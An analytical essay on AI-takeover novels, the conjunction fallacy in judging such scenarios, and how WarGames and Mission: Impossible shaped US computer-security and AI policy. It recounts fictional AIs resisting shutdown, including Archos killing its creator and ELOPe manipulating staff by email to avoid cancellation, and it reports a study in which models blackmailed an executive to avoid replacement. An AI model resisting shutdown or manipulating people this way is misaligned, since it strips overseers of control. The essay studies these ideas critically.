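Wilson, who studied at Carnegie Mellon University and worked as a robotics engineer, wrote the most conventional of the four plots. Professor Nicholas Wasserman creates Archos to see how far an AI can develop. Archos tells him that it wants to study life and that humanity no longer needs to pursue knowledge. When Wasserman tries to destroy it, Archos removes the oxygen from his sealed laboratory. It then makes a few household robots attack people to measure how humans respond, and a congresswoman proposes a robot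 defence law. Months later, cars hunt pedestrians, planes crash into streets and lifts drop their passengers.

The survivors wreck roads and buildings to slow the robots down. Members of the Osage Nation capture walking machines and reprogram them, and a repairman in Japan frees his android companion from Archos's control. She broadcasts a signal that frees other humanoid robots, and one of them destroys the computer in Alaska that Archos runs on. It's hard to see why an AI fascinated by life would fight such a wasteful war, or why one that can plan a worldwide surprise attack would keep itself in a single bunker.

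### The email program in *Avogadro Corp*

The Avogadro Corporation is a thinly disguised Google. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014) lists the company's search engine, advertising, phone software and email service, AvoMail. The company wants to add ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project, to AvoMail. ELOPe's lead developer, David Ryan, has the job of helping users write "more compelling, effective communications", as quoted in Warwick's *A cautionary tale about artificial intelligence*. ELOPe analyses the sender's and recipient's old emails to work out what appeals to the recipient, then rewrites the new message accordingly.

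Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review* on the website of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains what goes wrong. ELOPe uses far too much computing power, and a vice president threatens to cancel it unless the team fixes this. The team has already connected the prototype to the company's working systems. According to Hertling's synopsis of *Avogadro Corp*, Ryan then hides a directive in the software. In effect, he makes ELOPe use its skill at persuasion to keep its own project from being cancelled.

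Ryan's directive gives ELOPe a reason to do everything that follows. A cancelled project has failed, so ELOPe has to prevent cancellation, and more servers and information make it better at that. This is the argument for the indifferent machine, set in an office. Unlike the Phage, which evolves its urge to survive, ELOPe gets one from a programmer worried about his career. Howitt liked that Hertling spends little time on whether or how ELOPe becomes self-aware, and the plot would work about as well if it never did.

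ELOPe reads private chats and social media, listens to phone calls, requests servers and persuades developers to connect it to more systems. Ryan and his team are delighted at first, because the extra servers and programmers look like success. Hertling's best observation about people is probably that a team may not question an unexpected budget increase the way it would question a cut. ELOPe also earns money for Avogadro, which gives the company a reason to leave it alone. By the time its makers understand what is happening, ELOPe has robots guarding its machines and is using fake press releases to manipulate other companies and countries. They try to shut it down but evidently fail, since ELOPe is still running in the sequel.

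Most of ELOPe's methods already work for human criminals. Howitt calls them social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away money or access, and thinks most security professionals have seen them all. Between 2013 and 2015, for example, a Lithuanian named Evaldas Rimasauskas obtained more than $120 million from Google and Facebook with forged invoices and emails that appeared to come from one of their suppliers.

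Software that writes convincing messages came later. The investor Brad Feld, in a post that Hertling reprinted, expected the issues in *Avogadro Corp* to "impact us by 2015, if not sooner." In November 2015, Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* announced Smart Reply, "a deep neural network that writes email". Hertling (2015), in *Google Announces ELOPe*, wrote that Smart Reply was not exactly ELOPe but was getting closer. Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, reported that the feature accounted for about 12 per cent of replies sent from Google's Inbox app on mobile devices. A book by Ray Kurzweil, the second author, had helped to inspire Hertling's series. Wu (2018), in *Smart Compose*, introduced a tool that finishes the user's sentences.

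ELOPe is dangerous because it picks words for their effect on the reader and sends messages that nobody asked for. None of these tools did either. Smart Reply offered a few short answers that a person was likely to give, and the user chose one and pressed send. An email company might be able to train a program to pick words for their effect, since its servers hold both the requests and the replies. But deciding to hire programmers, as ELOPe does, would take much more than learning which phrasing gets a yes.

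More recent language models make that gap look smaller. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models control of an invented firm's email account. The model would read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers designed the situation to leave the models few other options, and they knew of no such case outside a test. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss the central idea of *Avogadro Corp*, that a program handling a company's email might use it to avoid being replaced.

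ELOPe's weapons are less convincing. A review also titled *Avogadro Corp* praises Hertling for explaining step by step how an AI might come to exist, but calls the way ELOPe gets access to weapons "plausible yet almost too easy". The reviewer had complained that fictional governments always put their new AI in charge of the missiles, and was sorry that a story that began with email also came to involve guns.

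| Novel | How the AI arises | What it wants | How it gains power | Whether people recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (1966) | A government builds it to control nuclear weapons | To prevent war, and later to improve humanity | It joins up with its Soviet counterpart and threatens cities | No; in the sequels Martians disable it, for their own ends |
| *Daemon* (2006) | A dying game designer leaves it to run after his death | Nothing of its own; it carries out his plan for a new social order | It infiltrates companies, then threatens some people and recruits others | No; in the sequel many people join it |
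| *Robopocalypse* (2011) | A scientist creates it to see how far AI can go | To study life and replace humanity as the seeker of knowledge | It takes over robots, cars and other machines | Yes, after a long war and with the help of freed robots |
| *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | A programmer hides a directive in an email tool | To keep its own project going | It persuades staff by email, then earns money and acquires weapons | No, though it turns out fairly friendly |

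Three of these machines pursue a purpose somebody gave them, and only Archos decides for itself that humanity is obsolete. The same three need little machinery of their own, because people carry out their instructions out of fear, in return for something, or because the request looks routine. These novels therefore answer a common objection to the idea of AI takeover, that a program without a body can't do much.

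### What a plot makes a writer work out

The best reason to take such novels seriously as thought experiments is that a novelist has to work out each step. An essayist can write that an AI "might acquire resources", but a novelist has to decide who approves the purchase, what the request looks like and why the finance department doesn't object. Working out these details can expose a gap that a general statement hides, as with the Phage's jump from computers to door locks. It also makes the author think about institutions. Jones had to ask why a sane government would give up its veto, and Suarez had to imagine what officials would do if telling the truth might bankrupt half the stock market.

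Scientists have borrowed from fiction in this way. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*. Eden objects to Hollywood but accepts that some science fiction has greatly helped people understand how AI might behave. He finds the *Terminator* films less compelling than the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who, like Ryan, sets off something he can't stop.

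Hertling also took notes at an OryCon panel on apocalyptic storytelling, where Wilson was one of the speakers. The notes include a comparison between writing such a story and running a simulation, in which the writer puts five people through a disaster and sees who lives. The comparison is too generous to fiction, because a real simulation can give a result that its builder neither expected nor wanted, while a novelist can change any result that spoils the book. A military war game might be a better model for anyone who wants to learn from a scenario, because someone else plays the enemy and tries to make the plan fail.

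The novelist David Brin defends frightening stories on different grounds. He calls some of them self-preventing prophecies, meaning warnings so vivid that people act and prevent the disaster. His main example is George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which he believes taught generations of readers to recognise and resist the kind of state it describes. If he is right, a novel's prediction may fail to come true because readers heeded the warning.

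When a novel warns of a disaster and none follows, the warning may have worked, or the danger may never have existed. No country has given a computer irreversible control of its missiles since *Colossus* was published in 1966. Perhaps the novel helped, but it seems at least as likely that presidents and generals never wanted to give up that power. To tell the difference, a historian would need to find somebody who planned to build such a system, or seriously considered it, and held back because of the novel. Nobody seems to have found such a person for any of these four novels.

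Some readers may even want to build what a story warns against. Tim Berners-Lee has named Clarke's takeover story "Dial F for Frankenstein" as one of his inspirations for the World Wide Web.

### Good stories and fictional evidence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed threats that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. He pointed out that much of what people hear about the future comes from films and novels, whose writers choose exciting events. Those events then seem likely because they are familiar, an effect Bostrom called the good-story bias. For example, he thought humanity might be much more likely to die out suddenly, with no warning and nothing to replace it, than to fight a war in which heroes drive back an army of robots. Hardly any films show sudden extinction because it would not be much fun to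 watch.

Bostrom concluded from this argument that people should give more weight to dull scenarios and less to dramatic ones, which he thought might raise their estimate of the total risk. Others often use it to dismiss the fear of AI takeover as something out of the movies. A story needs conflict, which usually means that the humans must have a chance, so fiction may lead audiences to overestimate both how likely machines are to rebel and how likely people are to beat them.

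Hertling's notes from the panel show how writers make this choice. Wilson said that turning technology against people was "really fun", that he wanted to know who the bad guys were, and that he wanted redemption. *Robopocalypse* has all of this. Another panellist, the fantasy writer E. E. Knight, said he liked scenarios in which everyone dies and praised *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's novel about the last survivors of a nuclear war. The bias therefore has exceptions, but even Shute's characters have months to prepare for the end, and the novel depends on that time.

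Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a related complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They knew these stories hadn't happened, but they reasoned from them much as a historian might reason from the fall of Rome. Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, turned on its makers because a screenwriter decided that it would, not because anyone had observed an AI doing so.

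Yudkowsky argued that even if a film is only a starting point for discussion, it affects the conclusions people reach. If a conversation begins with killer robots, the participants will argue about whether the robots would be that hostile or that clumsy, and may never consider possibilities that don't involve robots. He also noted that a novelist has to pick one outcome, while an honest forecaster can say "I don't know" and assign probabilities to several. Jones may well have been unsure whether a computer like Colossus would want to rule, but he had to choose one answer for his novel.

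His objection also applies to optimistic stories. Someone who trusts AI because of Data from *Star Trek* is generalising from fictional evidence, and so is someone who expects a rogue AI to turn out well because ELOPe does.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half of the students considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others considered an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake with the flood. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high guesses.)

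These estimates can't both be right. Any flood that an earthquake causes in California is also a flood in North America, so the general event must be at least as likely as the specific one. More generally, adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the result in 1983, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They also found it among professionals when they asked 115 analysts at a forecasting conference about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the break alone, and 0.47 per cent when the question added a Soviet invasion of Poland.

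The earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine because it supplies a cause. Novelists do this on every page. Readers are more likely to believe in ELOPe because they know about the vice president, the budget and the worried programmer, though each of these is one more thing that would have to happen. The plot of *Avogadro Corp* needs roughly these ten steps:

1. A company builds a program that really can make emails more persuasive.
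2. A manager threatens to cancel it.
3. A developer gives it a hidden instruction to protect the project.
4. Nobody who checks the code notices.
5. The program gets access to the staff's private messages.
6. It starts to write messages of its own.
7. Employees give it more servers because of those messages.
8. Programmers connect it to other systems.
9. The people it has deceived don't compare notes in time.
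10. The attempt to shut it down fails.

If each of the ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening, which is generous, and the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. A reader who finds every step likely may finish the book thinking that the whole story is about 90 per cent likely, when by her own estimates it probably won't happen. At 80 per cent per step, the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent.

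Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the other direction, by making an event look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each and multiplied these to get roughly 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One result doesn't prove the estimate was unreasonable, but a candidate who clears three hurdles is probably stronger than expected and so has a better chance of clearing the fourth. Yudkowsky later used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into so many stages that it is bound to look improbable.

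ELOPe's ten steps are connected in the same way. If its messages are good enough to get servers, they will probably also persuade programmers. In the extreme case, where the steps all happen together or not at all, the chance of the whole story is 90 per cent rather than 35. Some steps also make others less likely to succeed, since every extra server raises the chance that an accountant will ask questions. The right way to calculate the overall chance is to estimate each step's probability assuming all the earlier ones have happened, which is much harder than giving every step 90 per cent.

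Takeover in general can also be much more likely than any single plot. Suppose there were 20 independent routes to a takeover, each with a 2 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent, even though each story would look far-fetched. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be far smaller. The same applies to a scenario forecast such as *AI 2027*, which presents a prediction as a dated sequence of events.

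The students' answers are also partly defensible. Those who read only about a flood may not have thought of earthquakes, so their estimate was perhaps too low, and the more detailed question reminded the others of a real danger. In the same way, a reader who had never considered email as a route to power can reasonably raise her estimate of AI takeover after reading *Avogadro Corp*. But she should raise it for takeover by any route, and remember that there may be other routes that no novel has described.

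### Which lessons survive

A novel can show that a mechanism is possible if evidence outside the novel supports each part of the mechanism. People do obey fraudulent emails, and language models have tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid replacement, so *Avogadro Corp* is a fair answer to someone who says an email program could never do harm. *Robopocalypse* is a much weaker answer to someone who doubts that an AI would want to wage war, because the only evidence for Archos's motives is that Wilson gave it those motives.

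Questions about institutions also remain useful despite the objections, because they are worth asking even if the chance of a real ELOPe or Colossus is tiny. A company that runs AI systems can ask whether an email alone can get more servers approved, and whether anyone looks into an unexpected increase in a project's budget. It can test both with a fake request. A government can ask which of its decisions it could not reverse.

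The dates in these books have very little value as forecasts, though a generous reader can match almost any technological novel to the news. The 1990s passed without the Colossus that Jones imagined. Feld's 2015 looks better because of Smart Reply, but only if a button that suggests a short answer counts as the beginning of ELOPe. Howitt wrote in 2019 that many of the novel's predictions were "already reality", but the achievements he listed included the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which took place several months before the book came out.

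Readers can't judge how likely events are from a novel, however realistic it is, because a careful writer can make an unlikely chain of events as convincing as a likely one. A human victory is the weakest evidence, because the author can supply whatever the humans need to win. The narrator of Wilson's *Robopocalypse* is compiling a history of the war after it has ended, so readers know from the start that humanity survives, and Wilson only has to explain how.

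## WarGames, Mission: Impossible and two presidents

At least two films may have influenced American policy, each after a president watched it at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed a directive on computer security 15 months later. Joe Biden saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* in 2023 and signed an executive order on AI that October. The evidence for novels is weaker, and nobody seems to have found an official who changed a policy because of one about an AI takeover.

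### Reagan's question

In *WarGames*, a Seattle teenager named David Lightman has his computer dial one phone number after another in search of a games company. One of the machines that answers belongs to NORAD, the military command that watches for missile attacks on North America. David gets in with the password "Joshua", the name of the designer's dead son, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The military has just given this computer, the WOPR, control of its missiles, because 22 per cent of launch officers failed to fire in a surprise drill. The WOPR can't tell the game from a real war and tries to win it. It stops only after simulating every war it can and finding that nobody wins. The film is a borderline takeover story because the WOPR has no wish to rule, although for a few minutes the generals can't control whether the world survives.

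Reagan saw *WarGames* so early because of a family connection. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote it with Walter Parkes, grew up in Hollywood, and as a boy he served hors d'oeuvres when the Reagans came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he says he phoned Nancy Reagan's office to arrange a screening. The film opened on Friday 3 June 1983, and the Reagans watched it the next evening with a few of their staff. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was there and remembers that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?"

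The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed President Reagan's response to *WarGames* from interviews with participants and papers in Reagan's presidential library. According to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress on Wednesday 8 June to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and asked who had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the whole plot, while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey came back a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

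Vessey could answer quickly because his staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence. Latham had worked as an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He knew the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he assumed other countries could learn to do the same to American ones. In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies, and Latham became the main author of the resulting policy. Reagan signed it on 17 September 1984 as National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

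Weinberg's account leaves little doubt that Reagan saw the film. The evidence for the next step is weaker because it depends on what people told Kaplan decades later. Kaplan's article also quotes none of the memos, so it is unclear whether the officials who wrote them were still thinking about *WarGames* by 1984.

### What NSDD-145 ordered

Reagan's directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins by noting that computers and communications networks were merging. It warns that foreign nations were already exploiting such systems extensively and that terrorists and criminals could do so too, but it does not mention teenagers, hobbyists or missiles.

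What an agency had to do depended on whose information it held and how secret that information was:

- Agencies had to secure classified information by whatever means were necessary.
- They had to protect sensitive but unclassified government information in proportion to the threat, if losing it could harm national security.
- The government would encourage and advise private companies to protect their own sensitive information, and would help them where appropriate.

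Reagan put a group of cabinet members and other senior officials in charge of the policy, with a committee of about twenty departments and agencies beneath it. The assistant secretary of defence for command, control, communications and intelligence was to chair the committee. Latham, the directive's main author, held that post, so the directive expanded his own role.

The NSA gained the most. Its director became the "National Manager" for the security of government communications and computers, reporting to the secretary of defence. He could examine government systems for weaknesses, set minimum standards, and approve all security techniques and equipment. He would also review each department's planned spending on computer security every year. Reagan cancelled most of an earlier directive, signed by Jimmy Carter in 1977, which had covered only communications and had left much of the unclassified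 side to the Commerce Department.

NSDD-145 gave the NSA no power to compel a private company, so Kaplan overstates its reach when he writes that the directive put the agency in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including those of businesses and private individuals. Even within the government, the NSA's director needed a department head's approval to examine the department's facilities. The critics still had good reason to worry, because civilian departments hold a great deal of information about ordinary people, and an intelligence agency would now set the rules for any of it that somebody judged sensitive.

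In October 1986 John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, made this worry worse with a policy that expanded "sensitive" information to include financial, industrial and agricultural data. The White House withdrew it the following March, but Congress was already working on a law. Kaplan credits Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who chaired one of the House committees involved. Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 145.

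The bill became the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. It made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department now called NIST, responsible for writing security standards for unclassified federal computers. The bureau could draw on the NSA's technical advice, but the NSA kept control only of classified and certain military systems. The act also required every federal agency to identify its sensitive computers, write a plan to protect them and train the staff who used them.

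The committee that NSDD-145 called for met and issued policies, and it still exists as the Committee on National Security Systems, although MEL Magazine claims that privacy concerns kept the government from forming it. In 1990, President George H. W. Bush replaced the directive with one that applied only to national security systems. If *WarGames* led to NSDD-145, the most disputed part of the film's legacy lasted a little over three years.

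### A film clip in Congress

Glickman had come to the subject through three days of hearings that he opened before a House subcommittee on 26 September 1983. Television crews crowded the room. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), the audience saw a short clip from *WarGames* showing how easily an outsider could get into a computer. The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a group of young Milwaukee hackers who had named themselves after the local telephone code. The group had allegedly broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, the Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital in New York and other places.

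Patrick's methods were duller than David Lightman's. He explained that many computers still had their manufacturer's default passwords, which anyone could look up in the manual. The intruders had got into Los Alamos this way, then created an account called "Joshua" so that they could return. When a congressman asked Patrick when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, he answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door."

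The name of the account shows that at least one of the intruders knew the film, and *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, calls Patrick a fan. This doesn't mean *WarGames* taught them to hack, since children had done similar things years before it came out. The FBI pointed this out in testimony it prepared for the same hearings, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Computer Crime (1 of 2)*. In 1980 the bureau's New York office identified a group of middle-school pupils who had used their school's computer to get into more than 20 others in the United States and Canada and had destroyed a Canadian company's inventory and billing records.

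Glickman's subcommittee showed the clip but did not share the film's view of the danger. It concluded that authorised users posed the greatest threat, although the press kept writing about hackers. It had heard from Donn Parker, a computer crime expert, whose list of the largest cases included a $21.3 million bank embezzlement in 1981. The subcommittee recommended a national commission and a central office to advise civilian agencies. It suggested creating the office by expanding a Pentagon computer security centre or setting up a civilian equivalent. Five months later, Reagan chose something close to the first option, which Glickman's bill eventually replaced with the second.

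The House Judiciary Committee used the film more directly. Its July 1984 report on a computer crime bill described *WarGames* as "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities of the personal computer". The committee was praising the scenes in which David's computer dials through the telephone numbers, not the plot. Later retellings tend to omit this distinction.

Congress passed a version of the bill as part of a large crime package, and Reagan signed it in October 1984. According to a legal treatise, *The Computer Abuse Law of 1984* (2020), this was the first federal law that specifically covered crimes that target the computer itself. It was quite narrow, applying to people who used a computer without authorisation to obtain secrets, to see the financial records of banks and credit agencies, or to interfere with a government machine. The law could have applied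 to what David Lightman did at NORAD, but not to changing his grades on his school's computer earlier in the film.

Congress went further with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which added offences for fraud, damaging data and trading in passwords, and extended the law to some crimes that involved computers in more than one state. In *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), the Senate Judiciary Committee presented the bill as a set of additional penalties. The act, with many amendments, is still the main American law against hacking.

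### What was under way before the film

The strongest evidence that the film did not cause these laws is a hearing held on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened. The transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984), concerns legislation proposed by Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat who had already written his state's computer crime law. Don Edwards, the subcommittee's chairman, was the only member present, and Nelson came as a guest. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal bill in the previous Congress.

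Roger Olsen of the Justice Department told them that prosecutors had to force "the square peg of computer fraud into the round hole of theft" or some other old offence. His example was a man who stole software from his former employer by telephone. The man made about 50 calls, and federal prosecutors could charge him only because two of them crossed a state line. Olsen still said he "cannot, in all candor, represent that legislation in this area is clearly needed", because nobody had good statistics on computer crime.

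More than a decade later, the Senate Judiciary Committee gave much the same legal reason for the 1984 law. Prosecutors had needed a clear statement of what was illegal, and until then they had relied on statutes written for other crimes. The main argument for the law therefore did not come from *WarGames*.

The film could still have helped a stalled idea through Congress, and the timing seems to fit that possibility better. The House Committee on Small Business (1983) held a hearing on computer crime on 14 July 1983, six weeks after the film opened. *Attacks on computers*, a conference summary from Los Alamos, counts six computer crime bills in the House that session. But Nelson had reintroduced his bill early in the year, before the film's release, and 21 states had passed computer crime laws by October.

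The Reagan administration was slow to back a hacking law. In October 1983 the FBI planned to tell Congress that it supported two of the bills in principle, but that it had seen no dramatic increase in computer crime and had few problems prosecuting it under existing laws. A month later, five months after Reagan's question to Vessey, the Justice Department planned to testify that it had not yet decided whether a new law was desirable, according to the same folder at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. The White House papers show Reagan's officials trying to catch up with Congress, although Throwbacks, a pop culture website, describes him as leading the push for the law.

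The best clue to what had changed by the spring is in a second folder, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Computer Crime (2 of 2)*. In a memo of 28 March 1984, Robert McConnell of the Justice Department wrote that there was considerable support in Congress for a computer crime law "as the result of media attention". Nelson's bill now had 118 co-sponsors, and McConnell feared that the administration would be "left behind". He could have meant attention to the film, coverage of the 414s or both, and the two are hard to separate. The 414s were newsworthy without the film because they had hacked into a nuclear weapons laboratory. But *WarGames* had given reporters a ready-made way to describe them, and the hackers had made the comparison easier by using the film's password.

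A young White House lawyer named John Roberts, now the chief justice of the United States, also mixed up WarGames and the 414s' real break-ins. The Justice Department wanted courts to be able to confiscate a hacker's computer. In a memo of 16 April 1984, Roberts explained that this would deter the "junior high school computer whizzes" who broke into Los Alamos and pointed all the country's nuclear missiles at New Jersey. He was joking, and he didn't name the film, but the 414s had never touched a missile. The memo is good evidence that the story had shaped how people in Washington pictured a hacker, but not that it shaped the bill, which Roberts had only reviewed and found unobjectionable.

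Congress would probably have passed much the same hacking law within a few years without *WarGames*. The film may well have helped the law pass in 1984 by giving more members a reason to care about the problem. Only two had attended a hearing on it in 1982.

### Willis Ware's warning

The case for the film's influence on NSDD-145 is stronger, but Willis Ware complicates it. Ware was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica that did much of its work for the military. In April 1967, as the Pentagon prepared to build the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, he wrote a paper on the network's risks. He argued that a computer in a locked room was fairly safe, but that once people could reach it from elsewhere, someone with the right skills could get in and read whatever they liked.

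Lasker and Parkes wanted their hero to reach NORAD's computer by telephone, but they worried that the military would never connect it to a public line. Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND and called there for help. He reached Ware, who had worked on the software for the real NORAD computer. By Kaplan's account, Ware explained that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in.

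Ware was also a longtime friend of Latham's and had served on an NSA advisory board. He helped make the film's break-in plausible enough to alarm Reagan. His ideas had also reached Latham long before Latham answered Reagan's question, and Latham already knew, independently of the film, that networks were vulnerable.

The Pentagon had taken some notice of Ware's warnings, although Kaplan writes that they "went unheeded for decades". It had Ware lead a task force on computer security, which reported in 1970, and in 1981 it set up a Computer Security Center at the NSA. In August 1983, two months after the film came out, the centre published its criteria for judging whether a computer was secure, so its staff must have begun work on them much earlier. The NSA already had the "central technical center" that NSDD-145 required it to operate.

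The historian David Kirby calls it "the WarGames Effect" when scientists advise on a frightening film to win support for their cause. Ware's case only partly fits, because the screenwriters approached him and he seems to have had no plan to reach the president. His testimony to Glickman's subcommittee in October 1983 also differed from the film's message, as he told members that in business the technical threat was minimal for the moment and "the big threat is people within the system themselves".

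NSDD-145 fairly easily passes the first two of the four tests for a claim about policy, which concern viewing and timing. Its content partly matches the film's. Both are about outsiders getting into government computers over a network, but Latham was thinking of foreign spies, and nothing in the film suggests that the NSA should supervise civilian departments. That idea came from Latham's background and his view that the NSA was the agency that knew how to do the job.

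Some new policy would probably have appeared in the 1980s even without the film, because Carter's directive didn't cover computers, the NSA had a centre looking for a larger role, and Glickman's subcommittee was calling for national leadership by April 1984. But there is no obvious sign that anyone was drafting a presidential directive on computer security before June 1983. A question from the president gave Latham a reason to write one and made it harder for other departments to ignore him. The film probably brought the directive forward, perhaps by a year or more, and had little effect on what the directive ordered.

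New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) goes further and credits Reagan's viewing of the film with both the Pentagon's overhaul of computer security and the hacking law. The evidence for the first is much stronger. The article also describes science fiction writers influencing policy as advisers rather than through their novels. A council led by the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle sent Reagan reports on space, and he borrowed some of their language for the March 1983 speech that launched his missile defence plan.

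### The computer that controlled the missiles

In *WarGames*, a stranger can get into a military computer, and the computer can start a war. Reagan's officials and Congress acted on the first danger, but neither NSDD-145 nor the laws of 1984 and 1986 include instructions about which decisions people may hand over to a machine.

The second danger was realistic. In November 1979 a training scenario got into NORAD's live system and looked for several minutes like a massive Soviet attack. The following June a faulty computer chip produced two more false alarms. People checked the radars and satellites, found nothing and stood the bombers down. The WOPR's mistake of confusing a game with a war had nearly happened, but unlike the WOPR, the real computers couldn't launch anything.

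At least one senior officer, General James Hartinger, cared about that difference. Lasker and Parkes met Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, when they visited its headquarters in Colorado. Lasker told MEL Magazine that Hartinger loved the film's message about keeping humans in charge. Hartinger complained that the Defense Department was always trying to get humans "out of the loop" to move faster, and said he slept well knowing that he was in charge. If Lasker remembers this correctly, the pressure that creates the WOPR in the film was real, though nobody seems to have asked Vessey to look into it.

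David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, told the magazine he believes that after Reagan saw the film, officials took more systems offline and put more humans in the loop. He named no order or document, and NSDD-145 contains no such instruction. The United States did not publish a commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons until its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, nearly four decades after the film.

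Weinberg also rejected the idea that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons. He said Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his opinions about the weapons well before the Camp David screenings. Weinberg thought *WarGames* had at most reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of them. As a loyal aide, he might not want to admit that a film had guided the president, but his account fits the record. His denial concerned nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence on computer security.

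The government had good practical reasons to address hacking rather than computer control of missiles. Even without the film, it was easier to act on a danger for which somebody had already prepared a response. Vessey could confirm within a week that hacking was a real problem, the NSA wanted to deal with it, and several members of Congress had bills ready. No American computer had the power to launch missiles, so there was no machine to switch off, and if Hartinger was right about what the Pentagon wanted, an order about future machines would have had few supporters there.

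### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, Biden watched *Dead Reckoning*, in which the villain is an AI called the Entity that has escaped its makers' control and can get into almost any network. In the opening scene it fools the crew of a Russian submarine with a false sonar contact and sinks them with their own torpedo. It later imitates a colleague's voice to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way through Venice. American intelligence officers no longer trust their computers, so they have rooms full of people typing documents onto paper. Most governments want to control the Entity rather than destroy it, and Hunt chases the two halves of a key that might let someone control or destroy it.

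The claim about Biden comes from Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him at Camp David. When the executive order came out, Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" after the film. This is better evidence than usual that someone watched a film, because Reed was there and spoke within months. But Reed had led the work on the order and wanted people to see that the president took the subject seriously. The story also comes from Reed rather than Biden, whereas Vice President J. D. Vance has himself spoken of reading the forecast *AI 2027*.

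Work on the order was well under way by the time Biden is likely to have seen the film. The White House had published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April 2023 Biden discussed the risks of AI with his science advisers, in May he joined a meeting with the heads of four AI companies, and in June he met researchers in San Francisco. *Dead Reckoning* opened in American cinemas on 12 July. Nine days later the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said it was developing an executive order. The Associated Press didn't give a date for the screening, but even if Biden saw the film in its first week, his staff almost certainly didn't start the order because of it.

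Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, on subjects from civil rights and immigration to the screening of synthetic DNA. The part that dealt most directly with dangerous AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president require things of private companies. Companies had to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests. At the time, no company was known to have used that much computation to train a model.

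Some of the order sounds like *Dead Reckoning*. Among the dangerous abilities of a powerful model, it lists "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is a fair description of the Entity. It also required the Commerce Department to develop guidance on labelling AI-generated content, which might help against a faked voice. But both ideas had other sources. In July, the companies had promised to test whether their models could copy themselves and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and pictures. Reed said that Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

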